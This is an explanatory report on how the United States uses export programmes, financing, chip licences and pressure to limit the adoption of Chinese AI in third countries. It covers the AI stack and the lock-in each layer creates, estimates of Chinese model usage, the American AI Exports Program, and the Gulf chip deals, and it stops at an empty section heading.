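# How the United States uses deals and pressure to limit the spread of Chinese AI abroad

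## What is Washington trying to prevent?

Since the late 2010s the United States has tried to limit the spread of Chinese digital technology abroad. The effort began with mobile networks, when American diplomats urged allies not to buy 5G equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and it now centres on artificial intelligence (AI). Washington wants third countries to build on American chips, data centres and models. Third countries here are those whose choice of AI technology the United States and China compete to influence. Washington offers technology, finance and trade terms to governments that choose American AI, and threatens to withhold chips, computing power or market access from those that turn to Chinese suppliers.

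China also makes offers to other countries. Its companies give away capable models and undercut American prices for cloud services, and its state banks lend money for cables and data centres. The United States has led Pax Silica, a coalition on AI and its supply chains, since December 2025, and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese initiative, dates from July 2026.

American officials worry more about the dependence that can follow a sale than about the sale itself. A country that installs a Chinese system may need Chinese parts, software updates and engineers for years afterward. If it cannot do without them, the supplier has influence over it. The extent of that influence depends on what the country bought.

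### The AI stack and what each layer ties a buyer to

Engineers picture AI as a stack of layers, each dependent on the one below: chips at the bottom, then data centres and the cloud services that run in them, then models, then the applications people use. Official lists differ a little. Executive Order 14320, which President Trump signed in July 2025 to promote American AI exports, covers hardware, data pipelines and labelling, models, security measures and applications, according to New Lines Institute's *Tech Stack Diplomacy*.

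Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Very few firms can make them. *The AI Technology Stack* (Equitable Growth, 2025) names Nvidia, which designs the chips, TSMC, which manufactures them in Taiwan, and ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the circuits. The seller cannot easily switch off chips that a government has bought outright, but the government will later need replacements when boards fail, a place in the queue for the next generation, and updates to the software used to program the chips. The software is the hardest part to replace. Code written for Nvidia's tools must be reworked to run on Huawei's, so a country's engineers get to know one maker's products and plan around them.

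Data centres hold the chips and the power supply, cooling and networking they need. Cloud companies rent out this computing power, so the buyer owns little or nothing. The operator stores the data, installs the updates, decides who may log in, and answers to the courts and security services of its home country. Equitable Growth describes changing cloud providers as difficult and costly. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, similarly wrote that a country leaving an established system has to pay for new infrastructure, software and worker retraining, so the first supplier may stay for a long time.

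An AI model is the trained program that produces the answers, and customers depend less on its developer when they can run it themselves. Closed models, including the leading ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, stay on computers that the provider controls. Customers send in questions and get answers back, and the provider can change the price or end the service. An open-weight model is a file of trained parameters that anyone can download and run on their own machines. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, the best-known Chinese model families, are mostly open-weight. Once a government has the file, it can use the model without sending data to China, and nobody in Beijing can take it back. Governments can also tune these models on local data under national law, according to Hugging Face (2026), the company behind the main download site for them. But a government will still want the developer's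 next version, and its copy retains whatever the developer trained into it, including any censorship or subtle flattery of China, which are particular concerns of the Carnegie Endowment.

The top layer is applications, such as flood warnings, rail inspection, medical imaging and surveillance systems for "safe cities". Like any large software contract, they tie a buyer down through maintenance, data formats and staff who know only one system. Standards and skills affect every layer. The Carnegie Endowment argued that if a Chinese lender requires a data centre to follow Chinese technical standards, later bidders from elsewhere will struggle to fit their equipment in. On skills, Capital FM's opinion piece *The Great China-US Divide* describes a programme by UNESCO and the Chinese coding platform Codemao that has trained more than 1,200 Kenyan students. That number is tiny, but people tend to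 keep using the tools they learned on.

Cronin and Lai, in *How the US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, add payment systems, digital identity and cybersecurity to the list, and warn that the further up the Chinese technology stack a country goes, the harder it is to leave. They are probably right about a country that adopts the whole package. A country that downloads Qwen onto its own servers is in a very different position, so anyone who claims that AI gives China a hold over a government needs to specify which layer of the stack they mean.

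### How far Chinese AI has spread

Estimates of the Chinese share of the world's AI use range from about 7 per cent to about 75 per cent because they measure different things.

The low figure comes from visits to chatbot websites. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, uses estimates from the data firm Similarweb to count monthly visits to seven American and thirteen Chinese services in 135 countries. In August 2025 the American services received about 93 per cent of these visits. The Chinese share had jumped from 3 to 13 per cent in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and then fell back. Chinese services passed 10 per cent in 30 countries and 20 per cent in 11, with the biggest gains in developing countries and countries with close ties to Beijing. The count excludes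 phone apps, programs that access a model through a programming interface (an API), and models that people run on their own machines. Many Chinese models can be downloaded and the leading American ones can't, so Wang and Siler-Evans think their figure probably understates Chinese use.

The high figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send work to the model of their choice. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*, which relays a CNBC report from early December 2026, puts Chinese laboratories at 75 per cent of the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on OpenRouter over two weeks, and American ones at 17 per cent. But Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) gives a Chinese share of 48 per cent for a week in early October, against 40.3 per cent for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together.

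Part of that gap may come from how usage is classified. *DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 model tops global weekly usage rankings*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that 188 trillion tokens were used in a week in late October, and attributed 93.5 trillion to Chinese models and 22.5 trillion to American ones. More than a third of the tokens were not assigned to any country. Chinese models therefore had about half of the total, or about four-fifths of the tokens with a country assigned.

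OpenRouter is also an unusual market because its customers are developers who shop around. A bank with a direct contract with OpenAI, for example, does not appear in its data. Token counts also give cheap bulk work the same weight as expensive work. Between January and mid-November 2026, the volume of paid tokens on the platform grew 44-fold while spending grew 7.6-fold. And any company may host an open-weight model, so heavy use of DeepSeek does not necessarily bring business to a Chinese cloud provider. App downloads, which reflect ordinary consumers, are much closer to the website figures. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank whose analysis UA.News also relays, put American models at 81 per cent of downloads in the third quarter of 2026. So consumers still mostly use American chatbots, while many cost-conscious developers have switched to Chinese models.

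Model downloads show the same pattern among developers. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models on Hugging Face and found that Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, against 723 million for American ones. Chinese models had taken the lead only the previous summer. Any request for a model's files counts as a download, so automated software tests inflate the total, especially for small models. The count can also understate use, because a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers with it adds only one download. The report sorts models by where the developer is headquartered, so the Chinese total includes downloads by users in China.

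Use of Chinese models outside China matters most to Washington, but there is less evidence about it. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for language models that researchers had used, not just mentioned. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on a single model family, 37.1 per cent of those with a Chinese institutional affiliation used Chinese open-weight models, after statistical adjustment. Among those with no visible link to China, 9.2 per cent did, while 18.5 per cent used open-weight models from elsewhere. This is perhaps the cleanest measure of foreign uptake, though it covers only scientists who publish.

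Poverty cannot fully explain the appeal of Chinese models, because developers also use them widely in South Korea, a treaty ally of the United States with AI companies of its own. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) reports a count by the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Chinese models formed the base of 49.3 per cent of them, up from 22 per cent in 2025 and 1.2 per cent in 2023. The report appeared in a Chinese state newspaper, but it draws on South Korean newspapers and a South Korean study.

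Consumer use of Chinese AI abroad is concentrated where American products are scarce. Microsoft, a competitor of DeepSeek, estimated DeepSeek's market share at 56 per cent in Belarus and 49 per cent in Cuba, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). American services face restrictions in such places, and few people there use AI at all. In many countries, DeepSeek's popularity also tracked sales of Chinese phones on which it is the default chatbot. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* (2026) also points to use in Africa, where DeepSeek's free chatbot and partnerships with firms such as Huawei have helped it spread.

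China has a smaller presence lower down the stack, and the data there are less reliable. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 59 per cent of the world's capacity in hyperscale data centres, the very large ones that cloud companies run. That share includes their large American sites, so it is a poor guide to any particular foreign market. Chinese providers concentrate on a few regions, notably Southeast Asia, where they typically charge 20 to 40 per cent less than American competitors. Most public information about their expansion comes from company announcements. For instance, Alibaba Cloud plans new data centres in Brazil, France, the Netherlands, Mexico, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia and Dubai, according to *China expands global role in artificial intelligence development*. Some of these sites may never open, and the list does not show how many AI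 chips each would hold.

ECNS's *China spurs Africa's leap in AI technology* (2026), from Chinese state media, reports that the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE have supplied much of the equipment in Africa's data centres and mobile networks, but it gives no percentage. Supplying a data centre gives a company less control than operating it. The supplier has some leverage through parts and maintenance, but the local owner controls the facility.

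AI chips are China's scarcest AI export. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment judged that China could not make enough advanced chips for its own needs, let alone for sale abroad, because American export controls kept the best chipmaking machines out of its factories. Huawei's Ascend chips lag behind Nvidia's best but can run a finished model such as DeepSeek well enough for routine work, so exports could grow quickly if production did. Carnegie's judgement is well over a year old and concerns what China could produce, not how many Huawei chips are in foreign data centres. Business Standard reported in October 2026 that China had been closing the gap in chipmaking but still trailed.

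Most figures on the use of Chinese AI applications abroad come from Chinese state media. Global Times reports that weather services in more than 40 countries have used China's MAZU early-warning model through the cloud, with custom versions in seven. That count could include both services that rely on the model every day and services that tried it once.

In the broadest estimate, AidData, a research lab at the College of William & Mary that tracks Chinese state lending and grants, found that China has provided official loans or grants for projects that "use or enable" AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. Business Standard lists Nigeria, Zambia, Ghana, Bangladesh, Senegal, Cameroon and Kenya among the top recipients. Much of this money comes through the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. DFRLab's *AI cooperation under the shadow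 of China's Digital Silk Road* (2026) describes the Digital Silk Road as a central channel for Beijing's dealings with developing countries on AI.

"Use or enable" is a broad category, as an earlier count by AidData and RAND shows. Researchers ran data-mining tools over AidData's records of Chinese development finance, which began in 2000, and sorted the hits into AI applications and AI infrastructure. Solomon (2023), in *AidData and RAND release new dataset, report on China's AI exports*, explains that infrastructure included data centres and fibre-optic cables and dominated the early years. The count could therefore include a cable laid in 2006 for purposes unrelated to AI. Bouey, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *China's AI Exports Database (CAIED)*, count 155 projects worth $4.5 billion in 65 countries from 2000 to 2017, though Solomon gives 51 countries for the same projects.

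If the newer figure uses a similar definition, one project is enough to put a country among the 77, whether it is a national data centre or a set of hospital scanners. The count would then show how widely the projects are spread and little else. *China's Loans and Grants to Low- and Middle-Income Countries Dataset, Version 1.0* (Parks, Escobar and colleagues, 2025) records 23,816 Chinese-financed activities of every kind in 142 such countries, worth over $1.2 trillion between 2000 and 2023. AI is a small part of that. The count of 77 also excludes rich countries, commercial sales without state finance, and free downloads of Chinese models.

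Together, the figures show that China is strongest abroad in open-weight models, where users are least tied to the supplier, and weakest in chips. Its position in state-financed networks and data centres falls between the two, and the American argument is most persuasive there.

### The American case and the reply

The main security concerns are spying and, more importantly, control. A foreign government could use its companies' AI systems to spy on the people and agencies that rely on them, and Wang and Siler-Evans list a lower risk of this among the benefits of wide adoption of American AI. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reports that Emily Weinstein, of the congressional US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, said in June 2026 that cheap Chinese AI could create a "Huawei model on steroids", with countries reliant on Chinese infrastructure that does not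 work with American systems.

Much of this is forecast and analogy, and the best documentary support comes from Chinese lending in general. Lo describes in the *South China Morning Post* a study of 100 Chinese loan contracts signed with 24 countries between 2000 and 2020. The contracts commonly let the lender cancel the loan or speed up repayment if the borrower acts against Chinese interests, for instance by breaking off diplomatic relations. A government that borrows for a data centre on such terms gives Beijing leverage, whatever software the data centre runs.

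Washington is also concerned about revenue from abroad. A leading model is very expensive to develop before it earns anything, so a company with customers around the world can afford to build a better successor. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the same congressional commission, describes how China gets a similar advantage from low prices and open release, because wide adoption leads developers to improve the models and better models bring further adoption. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that China is working on every layer of AI at once, from chips to applications (Chan 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told senators that American chips should be "already there and already around the world" when China can export its own, MeriTalk reported.

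Revenue is the weak point of China's open models, since Alibaba earns nothing directly from a free download. Wei Sun of the research firm Counterpoint, cited by UA.News, thinks open models may steer customers towards their makers' cloud services and hardware, but says it is uncertain whether they will bring lasting income. American companies can still lose sales to free models, so China's open models may hurt those companies more than they enrich their Chinese backers.

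The Carnegie Endowment expects a country that supplies AI systems to others to have a say in their rules on data security, privacy and model safety. It adds that American firms could spread good practices this way, such as tighter data-centre security and safeguards against misuse. It also says that supplying the world's AI infrastructure would let Washington see what others are developing and, if necessary, cut off adversaries.

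These concerns may seem remote to a finance minister in a poor country. Public debt is already high across much of the developing world, and the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* warns that governments have little room for costly AI programmes. DeepSeek charges as little as 15 cents per million input tokens, compared with $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Dong-A Ilbo. ECNS describes young programmers in Nairobi using second-hand laptops to build an app that spots crop disease from a phone photo, the kind of business that free Chinese models make possible. Xinhua's *China's AI solutions power development, improve safety across Global South* (2026) reports that Cambodian shrimp farmers more than tripled their income per hectare with Chinese drones and water sensors, and that a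 Huawei system monitors South African railway lines for hazards.

These are showcase stories from state media, and the shrimp farmers' gain was reported without a comparison group. But the Hudson Institute, which is less friendly to China, also concedes in Google-sponsored research that China's strategy offers Southeast Asian countries immediate benefits. Practical benefits attract rich buyers too. The New Lines Institute notes that Airbnb's chief executive has said the company's customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen because it is fast and cheap.

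Wang and Siler-Evans tested whether price, language coverage or diplomacy explained the pattern of chatbot use and concluded that none of them did to any meaningful degree. Most people use free versions, so affordability matters much less to them than to the developers and ministries that pay for AI. The earlier AidData and RAND study found that officials and doctors in recipient countries liked the Chinese AI projects, but public opinion tended to be negative. According to Solomon, the public doubted that their own governments could use the technology well and keep data safe.

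A harder objection for Washington to answer is that its warnings about dependence also apply to American technology. The New Lines Institute sees the US export plan as an attempt to lock countries into American models and technology before China can compete. Customers who use closed American models or rent American cloud services depend more on their supplier than those who download a Chinese model. Axios reported that when Washington put export controls on Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, predicted that much of the world would come to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin. In its *World Development Report 2026* (2026), the World Bank expects US-Chinese rivalry to affect whether and how developing countries can get AI.

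The two sides' claims are mostly compatible. A cheap system can meet a real need this year and still narrow a country's choices within five years. Which effect matters more depends on the layer of technology, the contract and the available alternatives.

### Inducement, conditionality and coercion

Washington can influence a foreign government's choice between American and Chinese AI in several ways. Suppose, for example, that a health ministry wants a data centre for patient records and software that reads X-rays. An American consortium bids $100 million, and a Chinese company bids $70 million with a loan from a Chinese state bank.

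Washington first offers a low-interest loan that cuts the real cost of the American bid to $75 million. This is an inducement, a benefit offered in return for a policy choice. If the ministry refuses, it is no worse off than before.

To get the loan, the ministry must remove Huawei equipment from the hospital network, and the government must adopt American export controls on advanced chips. Attaching terms like these to a benefit is called conditionality. The ministry can still refuse and lose only the loan, but the American bid now costs more than it first appeared to, because someone has to pay for new routers.

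Finally, an American official says that if the Chinese company wins, Washington will block the AI chips the national university has ordered and raise tariffs on the country's textiles. This is coercion, a threat to impose a penalty or withdraw a benefit unless the government changes its policy. If the country refuses now, it will be worse off than if it had never received an offer.

The test is where the country ends up if it refuses, and that can be hard to apply. Suppose the university had no chips on order but had expected to get some. The American official would say that Washington was merely declining to be generous, while the rector would call it a threat. The distinction can also become less clear over time. Five years after the ministry takes the American loan, its hospitals may run on chips that need an American licence for every upgrade, so Washington can threaten to withdraw what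 it once offered as an inducement. The same terms apply to China. Its cheap loan is an inducement, and a clause that lets the bank demand early repayment over a diplomatic quarrel is conditionality that includes a threat.

The ministry could also buy the American data centre, run Qwen on it, and keep its Huawei network. Many governments would like to hedge like this, keeping ties with both powers so as not to depend on either. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of Indonesia's National Economic Council, said "We should be able to be part of both," in comments that Business Standard reported in October 2026.

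### Chronology

- 2019–2020: The first Trump administration presses allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks.
- October 2022: The Biden administration restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- 2024: Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came under American pressure to give up its Chinese holdings.
- January 2025: The Biden administration issues the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. DeepSeek releases R1.
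- May 2025: The second Trump administration announces that it will rescind the diffusion rule.
- July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, and President Trump signs Executive Order 14320 on AI exports.
- August 2025: China's State Council publishes its "AI+" plan, which includes support for AI in developing countries.
- December 2025: The United States launches Pax Silica. President Trump agrees to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China.
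- June 2026: Washington places export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Thirty-five countries sign the American "Declaration on AI Opportunity", also known as the AI Opportunity Statement. Kazakhstan joins Pax Silica.
- July 2026: Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Russia and other countries become founding members of WAICO in Shanghai.
- September 2026: The Trump administration adopts "super intelligence" as its official name for all AI.
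- October 2026: Business Standard reports the State Department's position that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while substantively engaging in initiatives with a competing vision.
- December 2026: Amazon releases its first open-weight model, and Nvidia plans to expand its own open family, Nemotron.

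## What does the United States offer countries that buy American AI?

Washington's main inducement is an export programme. The Commerce Department picks packages of American chips, software and services, and American officials offer them to foreign buyers, with help on financing and export licences. Commerce launched the programme as the American AI Exports Program, and by November 2026 called it the American SI Exports Program, in line with the administration's use of "super intelligence" (SI) for all AI.

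The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for spreading American AI systems, hardware and standards throughout the world, according to Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*. Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, gave the Commerce Department 90 days from that same month to set up a programme to extend American leadership in AI and reduce dependence on "AI technologies developed by our adversaries" (Federal Register, 2025).

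Commerce announced the launch on 21 October 2025, the last of the 90 days, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. The programme had nothing to offer buyers yet. Officials asked companies and researchers how it should work before opening applications on 1 April 2026. They named the first packages on 16 November, almost 16 months after the order.

### What a package contains and who can sell it

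The International Trade Administration, the branch of the Commerce Department that promotes exports, sets out the detailed rules in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A package must cover all five layers named in the executive order, from hardware and cloud services to applications for a particular use such as health care or farming. The companies supplying these layers apply together as a consortium. They don't need to have a buyer yet, but they must name at least one target country or region, identify the foreign competition there, and explain who would build, own and run the system.

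An American company must lead each consortium as its "anchor member", and the American subsidiary of a foreign company does not qualify. The biggest supplier by value in each layer must join. Commerce sets no minimum number of members, so a company with products in every layer could probably apply with few partners or none. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes a package that runs on Salesforce's own cloud architecture and includes AI agents that use models from Salesforce and other companies.

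At least 51 per cent of the value of the hardware in a package should come from manufacturing in the United States. That target could be hard to reach because TSMC makes so many of the chips in Taiwan, but Commerce can approve a package that misses it or reject one that meets it.

The rules on China are much stricter. No Chinese company may be a member, a subcontractor or a local partner, and no package may include a Chinese open-weight model, even one that an American company hosts and maintains. Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026) calls the exclusion near total. Applicants must disclose hardware from Chinese suppliers, which suggests that officials might make an exception for some minor parts.

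But the restrictions apply to the sellers. The call does not require buyers to remove their Huawei equipment or stop using Qwen elsewhere, so the programme on its own offers an incentive with few conditions. Chip licences, loan agreements and the technology clauses in American trade deals can still add tougher terms.

Foreign companies can contribute to the American AI packages, but only within limits. ITIF's *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025) reported that many governments were asking whether their own chips, models or applications could be part of the American stack. Commerce responded with a category called "National Champion Enterprises", which in exceptional cases lets a foreign company be the main supplier of hardware or models, but only in its home country. A Brazilian developer's closed model could go into a package for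 Brazil but not into one for Angola. The rule is looser for open-weight models. A French one could go into a package for any country, provided that an American company installs, tunes and supports it.

### From application to sale

Commerce planned to check each application for completeness within 14 working days and decide within another 60 days. The commerce secretary decides after consulting the departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. The program has no scoring formula and no limit on the number of winners, and it accepts any package the secretary judges to be in the national interest. A proposal has a stronger case if American help could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology, but the secretary may approve proposals for any market.

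Approval puts the package on a "menu" for foreign buyers. Suppose that the health ministry from the earlier example picks a $100 million data centre from it. American support could then come in at several points:

1. The US Trade and Development Agency pays for a feasibility study or technical advice before the ministry commits itself.
2. Embassy officials introduce the sellers to the right ministers and lobby for the bid.
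3. The consortium applies for a licence to export the chips, and Commerce gives the application priority.
4. The ministry borrows the money from a commercial bank, and the Export-Import Bank (EXIM), the government's export lender, promises to repay the bank if the ministry defaults. The bank can then charge less. On a ten-year loan of $100 million, a cut in the interest rate from 9 to 6 per cent would save the ministry about $2 million a year. EXIM can also lend to the ministry directly.
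5. If an American company will own the data centre and sell services from it, the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) can invest alongside it, or insure it against war, expropriation and currency trouble.

Commerce promises none of this. In the call it says that approval guarantees no licence, no loan, no particular lobbying effort and no customer.

Export finance has its own scheme, which EXIM (2026) launched on 21 May as ExportAI and now calls ExportSI. EXIM normally ties its support to an export's American content, which is a problem for AI hardware with parts from all over Asia. For exports that Commerce has approved, EXIM now also counts some of the foreign content and accepts a simple statement from the exporter instead of detailed certificates. In EXIM's own example, this increases support by more than $80 million, or about a third. Export controls still apply. Alper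 and Nellis report in *Trump administration seeks to supercharge US AI exports with billions in financing* that Commerce must license sensitive items such as Nvidia's advanced chips before a financing deal can go ahead.

### What has come of it so far

Companies had submitted 78 applications when the window closed at the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). Commerce named the first 33 packages on 16 November, about two months later than its timetable implied. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026) counts only 19 anchor companies, because several lead more than one consortium, and notes that selection brings access to government support rather than an export contract.

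A second type of application opened on 30 November for "on-demand" consortia, which each form around one foreign deal. They need to supply only the layers that the deal requires.

EXIM spoke at the launch of "potentially billions" for AI exports, but it named no borrower and no sum for any deal. The programme lists 33 offers, but no completed loan, delivery or working data centre under it appears to have become public by early December 2026. The lack of deliveries is unsurprising less than three weeks after the selection.

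The far larger sums in the news come from deals between governments. In November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced an agreement with Qatar that permits the export of tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips but is not an order for them (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

EXIM's future was also in doubt. According to *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Congress had to decide in December 2026 whether to renew the bank's authority or close it. A finance ministry with a ten-year project might reasonably wait for that decision.

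### Help for poorer countries and the open-model gap

Many developing countries would start with very little AI infrastructure. In mid-2025, only 33 countries had any public cloud capacity for AI within their borders, according to IFP, a Washington think tank that sent Commerce the most detailed critique of the programme. For countries without that capacity, advice and training may matter as much as chips.

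The Trade and Development Agency's studies are the best-established form of help. IFP cites the agency's audited figure of $231 in American exports for every dollar it spent in 2024, but this covers the agency's work in general and includes sales that companies might have made without a study. Under the executive order, the State Department should also help partner countries develop rules, data and infrastructure that suit American AI, which would make those countries better markets for American companies.

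Applicants may include training in a package, along with energy or telecoms links, but can win approval without it. IFP also wanted the packages to include testing kits, so that governments could check for themselves how secure an American model was and whether it complied with local law. The April call does not require these kits.

The United States has even less to offer as an alternative to Chinese open-weight models, the part of the stack where China is strongest abroad. Those models had under 2 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter as recently as late 2024, according to Lawfare. A consortium may include an American open-weight model in its package, but the call doesn't require one or offer extra support for including it. The existing American alternatives, such as Amazon's, are commercial products that a government can download without using the programme. Commerce offers little that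 would persuade developers abroad who use DeepSeek for free to switch.

### Do the packages suit the buyers?

The stalled data centre in Kenya is the usual example of a bundle that is too big. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced it in May 2024 with support from both governments and a planned capacity of one gigawatt. More than a year later, construction had reportedly not begun, partly because demand was too low. The plan predates the exports programme, but IFP fears that officials could repeat the mistake if they chase impressive numbers. It recommends smaller products, including an "AI in a box" that a hospital or ministry could run on its own premises. Chinese companies already sell such boxes, mostly in China, though Huawei and iFlytek advertise one for nearly 70 foreign countries.

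According to IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has defended the full stack by pointing to the difficulties foreign governments face, particularly in the Global South. A ministry with few engineers would presumably rather buy a working system than assemble one. IAPS sees some tension between offering a complete system and the administration's talk of allies building on American technology, since such a system leaves them little to build.

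Commerce has since relaxed the design. A consortium must still be able to supply all five layers, but a buyer can take only some of them, and the on-demand route doesn't require a full stack. This comes close to the modular approach that CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, had recommended. It largely resolves the complaint about size but does less for governments that don't yet know what they want. Leicht's *Making American AI Export Promotion Work* describes this problem as "underdefined supply" meeting "uninformed demand". According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), on-demand deals also start from an opportunity that the programme has identified, so an official has to notice the need first.

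IFP estimates that DFC and EXIM can together provide about $305 billion in financing over six years, across all industries. American cloud companies expected to invest more than twice that in AI in 2026 alone, so public money is unlikely to change their plans much. EXIM's leaders have also suggested that the bank's remaining $100 billion could all go to energy and critical minerals.

The American total works out at about $50 billion a year, roughly the annual average of the $1.2 trillion in Chinese loans and grants to developing countries that AidData recorded between 2000 and 2023. The comparison is rough because the American figure is a ceiling, while the Chinese figure covers past projects. Still, it suggests that Washington's weakness lies more in where the money goes and how much risk lenders accept than in the amount. NYU DRI's *America's AI Export Strategy* calls for a different attitude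 to risk and for including telecoms equipment in the stack.

The administration offers ExportAI, which has looser content rules and quicker paperwork. Trump also ordered the agencies to use their tools to support AI exports as far as the law allows. But EXIM still requires a reasonable assurance of repayment. This protects American taxpayers, but the countries most tempted by cheap Chinese loans may be the least likely to qualify for EXIM financing.

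The sales pitch is also a problem because it stresses American dominance. Trump's order lists "our continued technological dominance" among its purposes, and the America First Policy Institute, in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, looks forward to American AI becoming the global default. IFP warns that such language puts off governments that have resisted choosing sides for years, and that they may buy American products but keep them out of critical systems. Kratsios took a softer line in August 2025, telling Asian and Pacific governments that the United States wanted them to have the "AI sovereignty, data privacy, and technical customization" they demand.

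How much sovereignty a buyer gets depends on the contract. A data centre inside the country puts the equipment under local law, and confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it, can keep a ministry's records private from the cloud company. IFP recommends both, but it also prefers American-operated cloud services to outright sales of chips, partly because the operator can cut off access if necessary. A buyer worried about dependence would see that as the main drawback. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2026) argues that Washington offers sovereignty on its own terms while many countries are trying to rely less on the United States. Brookings wrote that the administration had "set fire to its own strategy" with the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's newest models, which made Kratsios's case even harder to make.

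The United States may also lack the staff to negotiate and carry out these deals. American officials spent a year in intensive talks with the United Arab Emirates before the AI agreements of May 2025, and IFP doubts that they could do the same in dozens of countries at once. Mondaq mentions reports of licensing backlogs and heavy staff losses at the Commerce Department, which would weaken the promise of faster licences.

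A standing menu is partly a response to this shortage, since an embassy can present a ready-made package without negotiating each part from scratch. Commerce has also set up a National SI Center, which the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes as the main gateway for these exports, and its trade staff work in 80 foreign markets. That figure doesn't show how many of them know about data centres. The licensing work is also growing. When Commerce named the 33 consortia, it was also extending licence requirements for advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia and three other countries, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a Chinese technology news report. IFP had recommended that the programme concentrate on places including Brazil and Indonesia. Priority in licensing is now worth more to sellers there, but only because they would otherwise wait longer for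 a licence.

A more fundamental doubt is whether the programme will increase sales at all. American companies already account for more than half of investment in AI data centres outside the United States, according to IFP. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) questions whether companies with working sales channels need the help, and warns that the government may claim their deals as political wins. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) make much the same complaint in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*. Consensus Drift's *An AI Exports Program Without a Map* predicts that consortia will drift towards easy markets and deals with friends in the administration.

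Commerce's response is to prefer contested markets, but this preference is only one consideration in a decision with no scores and no cap. IFP suggests judging the programme by how quickly data centres open, how heavily customers use them and whether they renew their contracts. The April call sets no targets for any of these measures.

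## What did the Gulf states give up to get American chips?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) gave up Chinese equipment and research partners, accepted American monitoring of its data centres and promised to invest heavily in the United States. Saudi Arabia promised less, at least in public. In return, Washington has let both countries buy some of the world's best AI chips, in stages and with conditions. These deals predate the export programme and involve far more money.

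Two state-backed companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia, buy most of the chips. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund.

### G42 breaks with its Chinese partners

G42 used to work with several Chinese companies, often on AI research. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, announced a break with them and gave America's technological lead as one reason, Fortune (2023) reported.

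Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. By then G42 had removed Huawei equipment from its operations and moved work onto Microsoft's cloud, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Microsoft said the investment was backed by a binding agreement with the US and UAE governments, the first of its kind. The deal also let Microsoft audit how G42 used its technology, which gave the company some of the work of an export-control inspector.

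Most of the public evidence that G42 cut its Chinese ties comes from the parties themselves. Members of Congress asked about it in February 2026, almost two years after the Microsoft deal. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, still qualified his answer, saying that to the best of his knowledge, after thorough due diligence, G42 had cut those ties.

G42 got money and a powerful American shareholder from this first exchange, but no lasting right to buy chips. The Biden administration still limited Emirati purchases, and the Commerce Department did not approve G42's own large order until November 2025, 19 months after Microsoft invested.

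### The May 2025 agreements, term by term

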